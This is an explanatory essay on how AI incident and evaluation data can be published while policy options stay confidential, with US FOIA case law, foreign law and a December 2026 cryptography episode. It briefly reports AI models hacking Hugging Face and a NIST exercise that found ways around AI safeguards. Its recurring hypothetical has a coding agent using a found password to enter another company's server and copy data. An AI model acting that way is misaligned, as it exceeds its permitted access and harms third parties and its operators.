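# Publishing AI incident and evaluation data while keeping policy options confidential

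## What gets published, what is held back, and for which reasons

AI companies and the public bodies that oversee them keep records of incidents and test results. They also keep papers about whether to delay a model, fine a company, warn the public or do nothing. Outsiders want the records so that they can learn from them and check on the people in charge. Officials and executives usually want to keep the papers about what to do next private, at least until they have decided, because they expect staff to give franker advice if it won't be quoted in a newspaper. Separating the two is difficult because facts and advice often appear in the same file, and sometimes in the same paragraph.

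Lawyers, accident investigators and central bankers have for decades had to decide what to publish and what to hold back. AI companies and their regulators are newer to these decisions, and faced them often in 2026. In July, for example, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this was one of several breaches that led some technology and government leaders to renew calls for curbs on AI.

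### The basic terms

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, in broader definitions, nearly did. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The public AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment. The EU's AI Act has a narrower category, the "serious incident", which requires actual harm: a death or serious damage to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's law also covers some cases where a model deceives its own developer and nobody has yet been harmed. The choice of definition affects what gets published even when nobody withholds anything, because an event below the threshold may never be recorded outside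 the company.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For example, researchers might give a model a hundred known software flaws and count how many it exploits. Developers report their evaluations and the safeguards they have added in a *system card*, a document they publish with a model.

*Factual material* means records of what happened or what someone measured, such as logs, dates, counts and test scores. An *option* is a course of action that decision-makers are still considering. Options are one kind of *deliberative material*, which also includes the advice, opinions and recommendations that people produce while working towards a decision.

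### From event to public summary

In a hypothetical case, a developer is testing a coding agent, a model that can run commands on a computer by itself. The agent finds a password in a file, uses it to log in to another company's server and copies some data.

The developer's systems log each command with its time. At this stage the developer holds nearly all the records, though the other company has its own server logs and a cloud provider may have records of the traffic. The developer may not notice the incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors raised the alarm in 38.3% of cases. Some incidents therefore reach the press or a customer complaint line before the developer has opened a file on them.

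Engineers then write an analysis. Some of it is fact, such as that the agent logged in at 14:02 and that the password had been in that file since March. Some of it is judgement, such as that the test environment was too loose and that the same thing will probably happen again. Even a count can involve judgement. If the agent logged in forty times in one night, the developer could report one incident or forty, and Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsettled problem. They also point out that investigators need organizational records as well as technical logs, to see, for example, who approved a change or how staff passed a warning up the company. Those records are hard to sort, because a manager's approval of the test on a given day is a fact, while the emails arguing over whether to approve it are deliberation.

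The next document is an options paper. The developer could cut its agents off from the network, suspend the model, or carry on with closer monitoring. Executives choose an option, and someone drafts a public summary, perhaps a blog post or a passage in the next system card.

If the event meets a legal threshold, the developer must also report it to a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, the deadline is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The regulator then has some of the facts and goes through the same steps. Its staff analyze the report and write their own options paper (open an investigation, demand more logs, issue guidance, close the file), a senior official decides, and the regulator may publish a summary. One event can therefore produce two options papers, held by two institutions with quite different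 rules about who may see them.

Government testing bodies usually evaluate a model before its release. In the United States the main one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Such a body holds its test questions, the model's answers and scores, and any advice its staff gave the developer or other officials. The results may be published in the developer's system card or a government report, or not published at all.

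### Freedom-of-information law

A freedom-of-information law gives the public a right to request government records and requires the government to justify a refusal. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), passed in 1966, anyone can send a federal agency a written request describing the records they want. The agency has 20 working days to respond, though it often takes far longer. It must release the records it finds unless one of nine exemptions applies, and if an exemption covers only part of a document, it must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the rest. For most exemptions, the agency can withhold a record only if it also reasonably foresees that release would do harm. A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue, and the agency must defend its decision in court. FOIA doesn't cover private companies, so it applies to the developer's logs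 in the invented case only once the developer has given an agency a copy.

### Five reasons for withholding

Most of the serious reasons for keeping an AI record private fall into five categories. The table gives the US legal test for each reason and the point at which it no longer applies.

| Reason | What the holder has to show | When the reason runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting deliberation (FOIA Exemption 5) | Staff wrote the record before a decision, as part of making it | The risk shrinks after the decision; the claim lapses once a record is 25 years old |
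| Security (Exemption 1, for classified records) | An official can describe the damage to national security that release could cause | When release would no longer help an attacker, for instance because defenders have fixed the flaw |
| Trade secrets (Exemption 4) | The information is commercial, came from a company, and the company really does keep it private | When it becomes public; there is no fixed date |
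| Privacy (Exemption 6) | The intrusion on a person outweighs the public's interest in the record | Often at once, if removing names and details is enough; otherwise it fades slowly |
| Pending investigation (Exemption 7(A)) | Release could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement | When the investigation and any case that follows are over |

One reason for withholding information cannot substitute for another. In the invented case, the log line giving the password's location is a bare fact, so a deliberation claim over it fails, but a security claim may well succeed until somebody changes the password. A memo on whether to fine the developer is clearly deliberative, but a security claim over it fails because no attacker could use the memo.

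Withholding a record for the wrong reason also keeps it closed for the wrong length of time. If an official labels a description of an unfixed flaw as deliberative, pressure to release the file grows once the agency has made its decision, when the flaw may still be unfixed. If the official instead labels embarrassing advice as a security matter, the advice could stay closed for decades, and nobody outside the agency could see that it contains no secret worth protecting. When two reasons apply to one page, each passage needs its own label, and the page is released in stages.

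Companies do not have to meet any of these FOIA tests when they write system cards, but readers can ask which of the five reasons explains a gap in a card and whether that reason still applies.

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise in October 2024, under a program of the US standards agency NIST, in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST never published the finished report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the aim was to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, while NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. If that account is right, NIST held the report back for political convenience, which is not a ground for withholding records under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

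### The cryptography findings of December 2026

An episode in early December 2026 illustrates several of these categories within a single week. It involved cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages, payments and passwords private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) had told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The private conversations had been going on since the summer.

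The government went public on December 2, when NSA (2026) issued a press release telling the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. It described the companies' discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat". In a joint statement the same day, NSA, the White House cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA wrote that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. These descriptions can both be true, but they leave different impressions. The agencies identified neither the companies nor the algorithms affected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets, after which the government and the companies coordinated their messages.

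On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there, but do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They also said they had promptly told the government and were moving up the migration of their own systems from several years out to the first half of 2027.

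They withheld which algorithms are weak, how the attacks work, and the exact dates of discovery. Security is a sound reason to withhold the technical details, and will remain one for a long time. NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so publishing an attack could expose old messages even after everyone has moved to new encryption. Withholding the dates is harder to justify, because they would help an attacker little, except perhaps by hinting at how much work the discovery took. The dates would also show how long the companies and the government had known before they warned anyone.

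Anthropic had made a different choice a few months earlier. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) gave details of new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The attacks affected no system in use, so withholding the details would have protected nobody.

Whether to limit the research itself was still under discussion. According to an AFP story published by Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography work. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, and that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The joint statement does not mention a request or a pause. The companies did write that slowing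 legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, a view they credited to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. AFP took this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing.

Protecting internal deliberation would justify withholding the NSA's memos on whether and how to limit such research. It's much less clear that it would justify withholding the request, which was a decision already made. Security is also a weak reason for keeping the request secret, because the agencies had already announced that the discoveries existed. VandeHei also claims that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without saying so publicly. Those decisions are no longer under discussion either, so keeping them secret would need some other justification.

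People still guessed at the withheld content, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged that the hidden discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken" in the cryptographers' sense. Withholding details for security has a limit, because attackers can also learn where to look from advice specific enough for defenders to act on.

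Soghoian also raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. There is no public evidence either way. But "security" can mean protecting defenders until they have fixed a flaw or protecting a government's own ability to exploit it, and only the first reason for secrecy ends when the flaw is fixed. The US government has a procedure for weighing such cases, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Soghoian considers it tilted toward secrecy and doubts that it even applies to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

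### Two senses of "selective disclosure"

In ordinary use, selective disclosure means publishing some information and withholding the rest, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on December 5. Securities lawyers use the term to mean telling some investors before others, for which *preferential disclosure* is a clearer name. Under Regulation FD, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2000, a listed company that deliberately gives important unpublished information to analysts or large shareholders must give it to the public at the same time. If it does so by accident, it must publish the information promptly.

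The December episode also involved preferential disclosure. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that Cloudflare had been briefed and that people should assume the two main kinds of public-key encryption on the web were affected. Briefing some companies early is normal in computer security, and often right, because the people who run the systems need time to repair them before attackers learn of the flaw. But it puts everyone else at a disadvantage. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak, so few of the people able to check the official account can do so in public.

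## Separating facts from recommendations in a government file

When someone asks a US agency for its file on an AI incident, an official has to decide which parts to release. The main rule for advice is Exemption 5 of FOIA, which covers memos and letters within or between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain. This gives agencies the same privileges they have in court, including the confidentiality of legal advice. The relevant privilege for options papers is the *deliberative process privilege*. In the standard description, from the Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co* (1975), it covers "advisory opinions, recommendations and deliberations" that form part of how government reaches its decisions.

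To withhold a passage on this ground, the agency must show that staff wrote it before the decision (*predecisional*) and as part of working out what to do (*deliberative*). As with most exemptions, the agency must still release separable facts, and for requests made since mid-2016, it can withhold the passage only if it foresees harm from release.

The record must also be internal. Documents that an agency exchanges with an outside party generally fall outside Exemption 5, as Justice Stephen Breyer noted in his dissent in the Supreme Court case *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club, Inc.* (2021). So if an AI developer sends a regulator an incident report full of opinions, the regulator can't call the report its own deliberation. To withhold it, the regulator would need another exemption, such as the one for trade secrets.

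### Was there a decision, and did the record come before it?

The *Sierra Club* case shows how hard it can be to tell when an agency has decided something. In 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a rule on industrial cooling-water intakes, which can trap and kill fish. Two wildlife agencies had to advise whether the rule would endanger protected species. In December 2013 their staff finished drafts concluding that it probably would. Senior officials neither approved the drafts nor sent them to the EPA. All three agencies kept talking, the EPA changed the rule, and in 2014 the wildlife agencies cleared the new version.

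The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked for the 2013 drafts. It argued that they were the wildlife agencies' final view of the 2013 version of the rule, and that they had a real effect because the EPA rewrote the rule after learning what the agencies were likely to conclude. The Supreme Court sided with the agencies, seven to two. Some proposals are dropped, and a document doesn't become a final decision just because nothing came after it. The Court looked at whether the agencies had treated the drafts as their settled view. It also held that a final decision must have legal consequences and that influencing another agency is not enough, since otherwise any email that changed an official's mind would count as a decision.

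Breyer agreed that rough working drafts deserve protection, but thought that a completed draft opinion was in effect the decision. He noted that from 2008 to 2015, one of the wildlife agencies conducted 6,829 formal consultations and issued only two final opinions finding danger to a species. The proposing agency normally learned of a problem from a draft and changed its plans before anyone wrote a final version. Similarly, government testers could tell an AI developer informally that a model looks unsafe, the developer could delay its release, and the file would never contain a final document to request.

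The majority responded to this worry by saying that courts should look past the label. The privilege does not apply if an agency has hidden what is really a final decision in a draft. Lawyers call the rules that an agency actually applies its *working law*, and an agency may not keep working law secret. If officials were already using an unpublished framework to decide which AI models a company may release, a requester would have a strong argument that the framework's criteria were working law, even if every page was marked "draft".

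A record can also come after one decision and before another. The D.C. Circuit's *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2021) arose from a 2007 ruse in which FBI agents posed as journalists to identify a student who had threatened to bomb his school. After the public learned of the ruse in 2014, press groups sued for the records, including emails in which the FBI's director, James Comey, and his colleagues worked on a letter to the *New York Times* defending the tactic. The court treated the emails as predecisional because, although the policy already existed, Congress and the press were urging the FBI to drop it, and the emails were part of deciding how to keep it. The court refused to protect draft slides for a White House briefing because they only explained the existing policy.

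### Was it part of the deliberation?

A record can be early and internal without being advice. In the FBI case, the Justice Department's inspector general (its internal watchdog) sent the FBI a draft report to check for errors. The FBI replied on a form with spaces for the place in the report, the fact in question and the correction. The government argued that these comments were as privileged as the draft, since comparing them with the final report would reveal which corrections the inspector general had accepted. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because the form left no room for opinion and the FBI, as the subject of the report, had no say over what belonged in it.

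In an earlier case, *Petroleum Information v. Interior* (1992), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the privilege did not cover a draft database. The Bureau of Land Management, part of the Interior Department, was building a computer file describing public land and had refused to release it to the Petroleum Information Corporation because it was unfinished. Staff will correct errors in a draft database, but correcting a land description is different from debating a policy. An agency's unfinished register of AI incidents would raise the same question.

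Agencies also have to describe withheld records well enough for a judge to tell whether they qualify for withholding. The Department of Justice's summary of *Government Accountability & Oversight v. SEC* (2025) describes a September 2025 ruling on internal emails at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The federal judge let the SEC withhold emails about its climate disclosure rule because its list of withheld records (a Vaughn index) identified the rule, but rejected three entries that mentioned only "various rulemakings". Without knowing which rules those emails concerned, the judge could not tell whether they came before any decision, and doubted that "noteworthy updates, and upcoming meetings" involved deliberation at all.

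### Taking the facts out

The rule that agencies must release the facts in a confidential memo dates from a dispute over a nuclear test. In July 1971 a Washington newspaper reported that President Nixon had received conflicting advice about an underground test planned for that autumn on Amchitka Island in Alaska. Congresswoman Patsy Mink and 32 colleagues sued for the documents. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973) the Supreme Court wrote that purely factual material in a deliberative memo is generally available if the agency can separate it without compromising the rest.

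The Court based the distinction between facts and advice on the exemption's drafting history. An early version protected only documents dealing "solely" with law or policy, so a single fact in a memo could have exposed all the advice around it. Congress dropped that wording, but the Court thought it would be just as wrong to let an agency hide a fact by placing it in a memo full of advice. FOIA now explicitly requires agencies to release the separable parts of a record.

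It is easy to separate the fact from the recommendation in a sentence such as "the agent reached 312 accounts, and we should suspend testing". It is harder when an official has chosen which facts to include and that choice is the useful part of the advice.

### When the choice of facts is itself advice

In 1972 the head of the EPA, William Ruckelshaus, had to decide whether to ban the remaining uses of the pesticide DDT. The hearings had produced a record of more than 9,200 pages. Staff wrote him two summaries, one of DDT's risks and one of its benefits. He cancelled the registrations. Montrose Chemical, which opposed the ban, asked for the summaries, arguing that a summary of facts is still factual.

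The D.C. Circuit's *Montrose Chemical Corporation of California v. Russell E. Train* (1974) reached the opposite result. The court reasoned that staff who pull the important evidence out of a huge record are judging what matters, even when they copy it word for word. It compared them to a law clerk sifting evidence for a judge. Montrose already had all the facts, so it could learn from the summaries only which ones Ruckelshaus's advisers had thought important. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), Ruckelshaus had sworn that the staff's work referred only to material that was already public.

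The reasoning is partly sound, because an official who reads that staff picked six studies out of two hundred learns a good deal about their view of the other 194. But somebody chooses the contents of every factual document. An engineer who extracts the log entries between 14:00 and 15:00, for example, has chosen the hour. If any choice were enough to justify withholding a document, an agency could withhold every extract and table it produced, and *Mink* would have very little effect.

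*Montrose* is easier to accept because all the evidence was already on the public record, and the court noted that the result might be different otherwise. If some facts appeared only in a staff memo, the government would have to put them into the public record, separate from the analysis. Ruckelshaus had also published a 50-page decision giving his evidence and reasons, so the public could judge the DDT ban without seeing the staff summaries. AI incidents usually meet neither condition, because the logs are private and the agency may publish only a paragraph.

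The ruling also protects bad summaries, because the D.C. Circuit held that staff mistakes, such as leaving out important evidence or even grossly distorting it, were part of the deliberation too. Someone who suspects that a staff summary misled the decision-maker can't get the summary to check. They can compare the published decision with the full record, but that is a poor substitute when the record is 9,200 pages long or a few million log lines, and it is impossible when the record is secret.

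Later cases give some idea of where the exception stops. *Mapother v. Department of Justice* (1993) concerned a request for the report behind the Attorney General's decision to bar Kurt Waldheim, a former UN Secretary-General and president of Austria, from the United States because of his wartime activities under the Nazis. According to the Department of Justice's summary, the D.C. Circuit found that staff had used judgement to extract the relevant material from a vast number of documents. But the court still ordered the release of a chronology of Waldheim's activities, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Appeals court allows secrecy of most of report on Waldheim's wartime activities*. This was probably because arranging events by date reveals much less about what the staff thought of them.

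FOIA Wiki's *Deliberative Process Privilege* describes a case in which the same court ordered an agency to release a chronological collection of statements that an organization had made during an audit. The government had not explained what judgement went into compiling it. A sensible way to apply these cases is to ask whether another person, given the same records and a neutral instruction such as "list every login that night", would produce roughly the same document. If so, the selection reveals little advice, and the agency should release the document.

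### Foreseeable harm

Until 2016, an agency could usually withhold a record by proving it was privileged. Congress then added the harm requirement, partly because it thought agencies were overusing the exemptions. A House report described the deliberative process privilege as the most used and the most concerning.

In the FBI case, the D.C. Circuit held that an agency must explain concretely why releasing a particular kind of record would damage its deliberations, not just that it could. Embarrassment does not count as damage. The FBI had submitted two general paragraphs claiming that disclosure would make staff less candid, and the judges found that the wording had hardly changed from an FBI declaration from 2008. They concluded that the government had not justified withholding the inspector general's drafts, even though the drafts were privileged. The emails about the letter and about changing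 the policy stayed secret because they showed senior officials discussing undercover tactics in the middle of a crisis, and the harm from releasing them was obvious from that context.

An agency that loses on this point may get another chance. The case went back to the lower court, where the judge found the government's declarations sufficient and ruled in its favor in June 2022, according to the Department of Justice's *The Reps. Comm. for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2022).

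The standard is also easier to meet than the FBI ruling suggests. In the 2025 case, the SEC's lawyer argued that disclosure would make staff reluctant to write down their views, slow down rulemaking and confuse the public. This was quite close to what the D.C. Circuit had called boilerplate, but the judge accepted it for the climate rule emails because the lawyer had tied the harms to a specific rule. In practice, an agency seems to pass if it explains what staff were discussing and why candor mattered at that point, without having to prove that anyone would actually have kept quiet.

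### An imagined file

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose coding agent logged in to another company's server during a test, reports this to a federal agency. Agency staff obtain the logs, run their own tests on the model and write a paper for the agency's head, who can issue guidance, require closer monitoring of tests, or ask the developer to suspend the model. The head decides to require closer monitoring "for the reasons in the staff paper".

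The table gives the likely result for each item under Exemption 5 alone. The password's location, for example, might still be protected on security grounds.

| Item in the file | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline from the logs | Release | Release |
| Count of affected accounts | Release, with the definition of "affected" | Release |
| Score of 14 out of 20 tasks | Release | Release |
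| Staff severity rating | Withhold, unless the rating has consequences of its own | Release if the staff paper relies on it |
| 10% estimate of recurrence | Depends on how staff produced it | Release if the staff paper relies on it |
| Three options with costs | Withhold the advice; release existing prices and bills | Release the reasons for option two, including comparisons with the others |
| Draft press summary | Withhold if the agency can show harm | Often still withhold, but the argument is weaker |
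| Signed decision | Does not exist yet | Release |

The timeline is the easiest item to separate because staff took it from logs that existed before anyone was weighing options. Separation is harder if staff picked out of 40,000 log lines the twelve they thought damning, because the agency could then argue, as in *Montrose*, that the choice was advice. But *Montrose* depended on the underlying records being public, and these logs are not. The agency should release all the log entries for the period, or enough of them that the selection no longer reveals what staff thought.

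The count depends on how it is defined. The agent may have opened 312 accounts and been able to open 4,100. Choosing which figure to put in a headline takes judgement, but both are facts, and the agency can release both. It can't withhold the count just because it is provisional. In a dispute over the 1990 census, the Ninth Circuit ordered the Commerce Department to release population figures that the department had adjusted for people the census missed and then decided not to use. According to a Department of Justice summary, the court held that the numbers would reveal nothing about the deliberations and that inaccuracy is not a ground for withholding.

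Someone also had to choose the 20 tasks and decide what counted as a pass. Those choices shaped the score, but it is still a record of what the model did. The agency may have a good reason to withhold the tasks so that it can use them again, but that isn't a reason to withhold the score of 14.

The severity rating is one of the harder items to classify. If an analyst weighed the evidence and wrote "high", that is an opinion, and the agency can probably withhold it before the decision. If the agency's rules make every incident with more than 100 affected accounts "high", the analyst has only applied a rule, and there is little deliberation to protect. If a "high" rating also has an automatic effect, such as setting a deadline for the developer, it begins to look like a decision with legal consequences, whatever staff call it.

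The 10% estimate is even harder to classify. Staff might have rerun the test twenty times and seen the agent break in twice. In that case, "2 out of 20" is a measurement, but the claim that the same rate will hold in future is a prediction. Or an experienced analyst might have chosen 10% by judgment, which makes it an opinion. Most estimates fall somewhere between, because they come from putting test results into a model whose assumptions people chose. A later case about the 2000 census gives some support for releasing these as well. The Ninth Circuit held that statistically adjusted data were neither predecisional nor deliberative, although adjusting a census means choosing a method.

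However, 2022 training slides from the American Society of Access Professionals, an association for people who handle access requests, list "elastic facts" among the facts an agency may withhold. These are figures that are not really fixed, such as prices in a contract bid. A forecast that staff revise at each meeting fits that description. I expect courts to differ over the 10% figure.

A careful agency would immediately release the twenty reruns and a description of the method, and withhold only the analyst's adjustment until the decision is made.

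The options and their projected costs are advice. A cloud provider's bill or published price that staff used to calculate those costs is a fact, and the agency can release it separately.

If staff wrote the press summary before the decision, or to work out how to defend a contested one, it resembles the emails about Comey's letter. If they wrote it afterwards only to explain the decision, it resembles the FBI's slides, and the privilege fails. But the agency can't use the draft to hide a fact. If a draft gave the figure of 4,100 accounts and the published version left it out, a requester may have no right to see the edit, but has a right to the figure from the records it came from.

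### How a signature makes the staff paper public

The signed decision in this file relies on the staff paper for all its reasons. Under the rule in *Sears*, as the D.C. Circuit quotes it, Exemption 5 stops protecting a memo when the agency "chooses expressly to adopt or incorporate by reference" its contents. Once the agency's head signs, the staff's reasons for option two become the agency's reasons, and the public can obtain them.

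When a decision adopts a paper as its explanation, the agency may also have to release items that are hard to classify as fact or recommendation. If the paper recommends only monitoring because the chance of recurrence is just 10%, that estimate becomes part of the official explanation, however staff arrived at it. If the paper rejects suspension as too expensive, the agency must release the cost comparison too. A separate note in which one official argued for suspension stays protected because the decision does not mention it, provided the agency can show that releasing it would cause harm.

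Earlier drafts of the paper also remain protected. In the FBI case, the press groups argued that passages from the inspector general's drafts were no longer protected if they appeared in the final report. The court replied that those passages were already public in the report, and that marking which parts of a draft had survived would reveal how it had been edited.

The staff paper would have stayed closed if the decision had read "I approve option two." According to Department of Justice training slides, accepting a paper's bottom-line recommendation without expressly approving its reasons is not adoption, so the choice would be public but the reasons would stay secret.

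There is a decent argument for this rule. One purpose of the privilege is to avoid misleading the public with reasons that were not the agency's real ones, and the agency head might have chosen monitoring for a reason that isn't in the paper. But the rule also rewards officials who explain less. A cautious lawyer would strike out "for the reasons in the staff paper" before the head signed, and the public would know less about the decision. Agencies could avoid the problem by publishing a decision with its own facts and reasons, as Ruckelshaus did.

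Using the staff paper could also make it public. If staff later rated other incidents by the paper's severity scale, the scale would be working law, even if no decision had ever cited it. Adoption and use remove only the deliberative protection, so the agency could still black out a description of an unfixed flaw under another exemption.

### Laws that protect facts by their wording

US courts worked out most of the treatment of facts case by case, but Australia's Freedom of Information Act addresses facts in its text. Section 47C covers opinions, advice, recommendations and consultations in a government's deliberations, and excludes "purely factual material". The country's information regulator, the OAIC, explains in *Part 6 Conditional exemptions* that this exclusion lets the public see the material that officials used. Material that an agency obtained before anyone knew it would be used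 in deliberations is not deliberative either, so the logs in the imagined file would be outside the exemption.

The wording does not remove the difficulty that *Montrose* raised. The OAIC says that calling something a fact may itself be an opinion, and that officials may withhold facts so bound up with advice that separating the two is impractical. It also says that a deliberative process may include a collection of facts and the "pattern" of facts that officials considered, which is close to the idea that selecting facts is a form of advice.

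Australia goes further than the United States in disclosing technical work. The exemption does not cover reports by scientific or technical experts, including reports of test results, even when the experts give opinions. Engineering counts as technical, but economics and the other social sciences do not count as scientific. If the agency's engineers wrote their own report on the test, the score would be open, and probably the 10% estimate and the severity rating too, regardless of whether they counted as facts. An economist's projection of what suspension would cost would not get the same treatment. The exemption also does not cover formal statements of reasons for final decisions in individual cases.

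Even when a document contains real advice, an Australian agency has to apply a public interest test that favors disclosure. Exemption 5 of the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has no equivalent test. In *Mink*, the Supreme Court noted that FOIA does not allow courts to consider how much a particular requester needs a record, and the harm test added in 2016 concerns only the damage that release would cause.

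The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 depends more on timing. The exemption in section 35 covers information about the making of government policy, including facts. Once the government has taken its decision, the exemption no longer covers statistics used as background to it. For other facts used as background to decisions, the Act requires officials weighing the public interest to give particular regard to disclosure.

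Section 36 covers information whose release would harm the conduct of public affairs, for example by inhibiting frank advice. It normally depends on the reasonable opinion of a "qualified person", such as a minister. The Act drops that requirement for statistics, so the public body has to show the likely harm directly and cannot rely on a minister's opinion alone.

A decision about one developer is probably not "government policy", so section 36 would fit the imagined file better. If the same file were background to a new national policy on testing AI agents, section 35 would apply, and the agency could argue for withholding the score of 14 out of 20 until ministers had decided. A US agency could not use the deliberative process privilege to withhold the score. After the decision, the UK requester's case would depend on whether one score counts as "statistical information", a term the Act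 does not define. The twenty reruns behind the 10% estimate would more plausibly count than a percentage that an analyst wrote down from experience.

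## Whether confidential deliberation leads to better decisions

The rules described so far protect advice because judges and legislators believe that officials decide better when they can argue in private. Agencies seldom have to prove this. In the SEC case, a lawyer's account of what staff were discussing and why candor mattered was enough. Economists have tested this belief, mainly on central banks, and found that publishing deliberations makes some people more cautious in debate. It also seems to make them prepare better, and the gain from preparation may outweigh the loss from caution.

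### The case for keeping options private

The most common argument for confidentiality is that people may say less when they expect strangers to read their words, which critics of disclosure call the *chilling effect*. In the imagined file, an analyst who favors suspending the model might keep quiet because the developer is a possible future employer, or because it would be embarrassing if the suspension later looked foolish. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, made this argument to Congress in 1993. He said that policymakers often test new ideas on each other and reject many of them, and that if they had to fear publication of their half-formed thoughts, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" (quoted in Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018, *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*).

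The main objection to confidentiality is that publicity can also improve advice, because an analyst who may have to defend a figure in public has more reason to check it. Advisers also often care most about what their boss thinks, and the boss hears the advice whether or not anyone publishes it. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the Federal Reserve's decisions have historically followed the chair's preferences much more closely than any other member's. A member who wants to get along with the chair has a reason to hold back even in a confidential meeting.

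Another argument for confidentiality is that the public may mistake a rejected idea for a plan. If the options paper leaks, a newspaper could report that the regulator wants to shut the model down, when staff had listed suspension only for completeness. Such confusion is a real nuisance before the decision, but the argument is weak afterwards, when the agency can publish what it chose and why. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes while staff are still deciding. For example, staff might reject cutting the agents off from the network because they think the work would take the developer three weeks, and never hear from an engineer at another company who knows it takes an afternoon.

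The remaining argument is that markets, lobbyists and regulated firms could act on the options before the agency does. A developer that learned of a possible suspension might hurry out a release, customers might leave, and investors might sell. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) quotes Greenspan's warning that market reactions to published deliberations about future moves would cause "a significant loss of flexibility". This argument doesn't depend on anyone's psychology, and it seems to me the strongest of the three for keeping options confidential before a decision.

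However, confidentiality works only if the people who would act on the options don't already know them, and insiders often do. Part of the pressure on the Federal Reserve in 1993 came from Congressman Henry Gonzalez, who was angry that it was so closed to the public while sensitive information leaked to the markets. The US government has likewise briefed some firms on its framework for reviewing AI models without publishing it. In the imagined file, the agency would probably have to ask the developer what a suspension would cost, so the developer would know that suspension was being considered, while the company whose server the agent entered might not. Confidentiality would then keep the options from the people most likely to object to a lenient choice, and do little to stop the developer from lobbying for one.

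### Prat's model of the wrong kind of transparency

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) formalizes the frankness argument. Economists already knew that seeing more never hurts an employer who can write a contract tying pay to whatever she observes. Prat looked at cases without such contracts, where an expert's reward is a reputation for being good at the job. He left aside leaks to rivals or enemies and asked whether secrecy could help purely by changing the expert's incentives.

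In the model, an expert (the *agent*) acts for someone else (the *principal*), and neither knows how able the expert is. The world is in one of two states. The expert receives a private signal about the state, which is more accurate if the expert is able, and then picks one of two actions. The outcome is good if the action matches the state and bad otherwise. The expert wants only to raise the principal's belief that he is able, while the principal wants good outcomes and to learn whom to trust.

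Prat's worked example is abstract, but we can fill it in with a government adviser who has to warn against an AI model or clear it. Half of all models are dangerous and half of all advisers are able. An able adviser always recognizes a dangerous model, but can only guess when the model is safe. A weak adviser guesses every time. If advisers report honestly and the public sees both the advice and how the model turned out, it will form these beliefs about the chance that an adviser is able:

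| Advice | Model turns out dangerous | Model turns out safe |
|---|---|---|
| Warned | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Cleared | 0 | 1/2 |

An adviser who warns about a model never looks worse to the public than one who clears it, and sometimes looks much better. So even advisers whose own evidence suggests the model is safe will warn. Since they all give the same advice, the public learns nothing about which advisers are competent, and the advice is right half the time.

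Now suppose that the public sees only whether the adviser was right. Its belief that the adviser is able rises to 3/5 after a success and falls after a failure, so the adviser does best by following the evidence to be right as often as possible. The advice is now right 5/8 of the time. It is right three quarters of the time for dangerous models, because able advisers always catch them and weak ones catch half, and half the time for safe ones. An expert has a reason to do well when the public sees the consequences of the expert's behavior, but a reason to do what an able person would be expected to do when the public sees the action.

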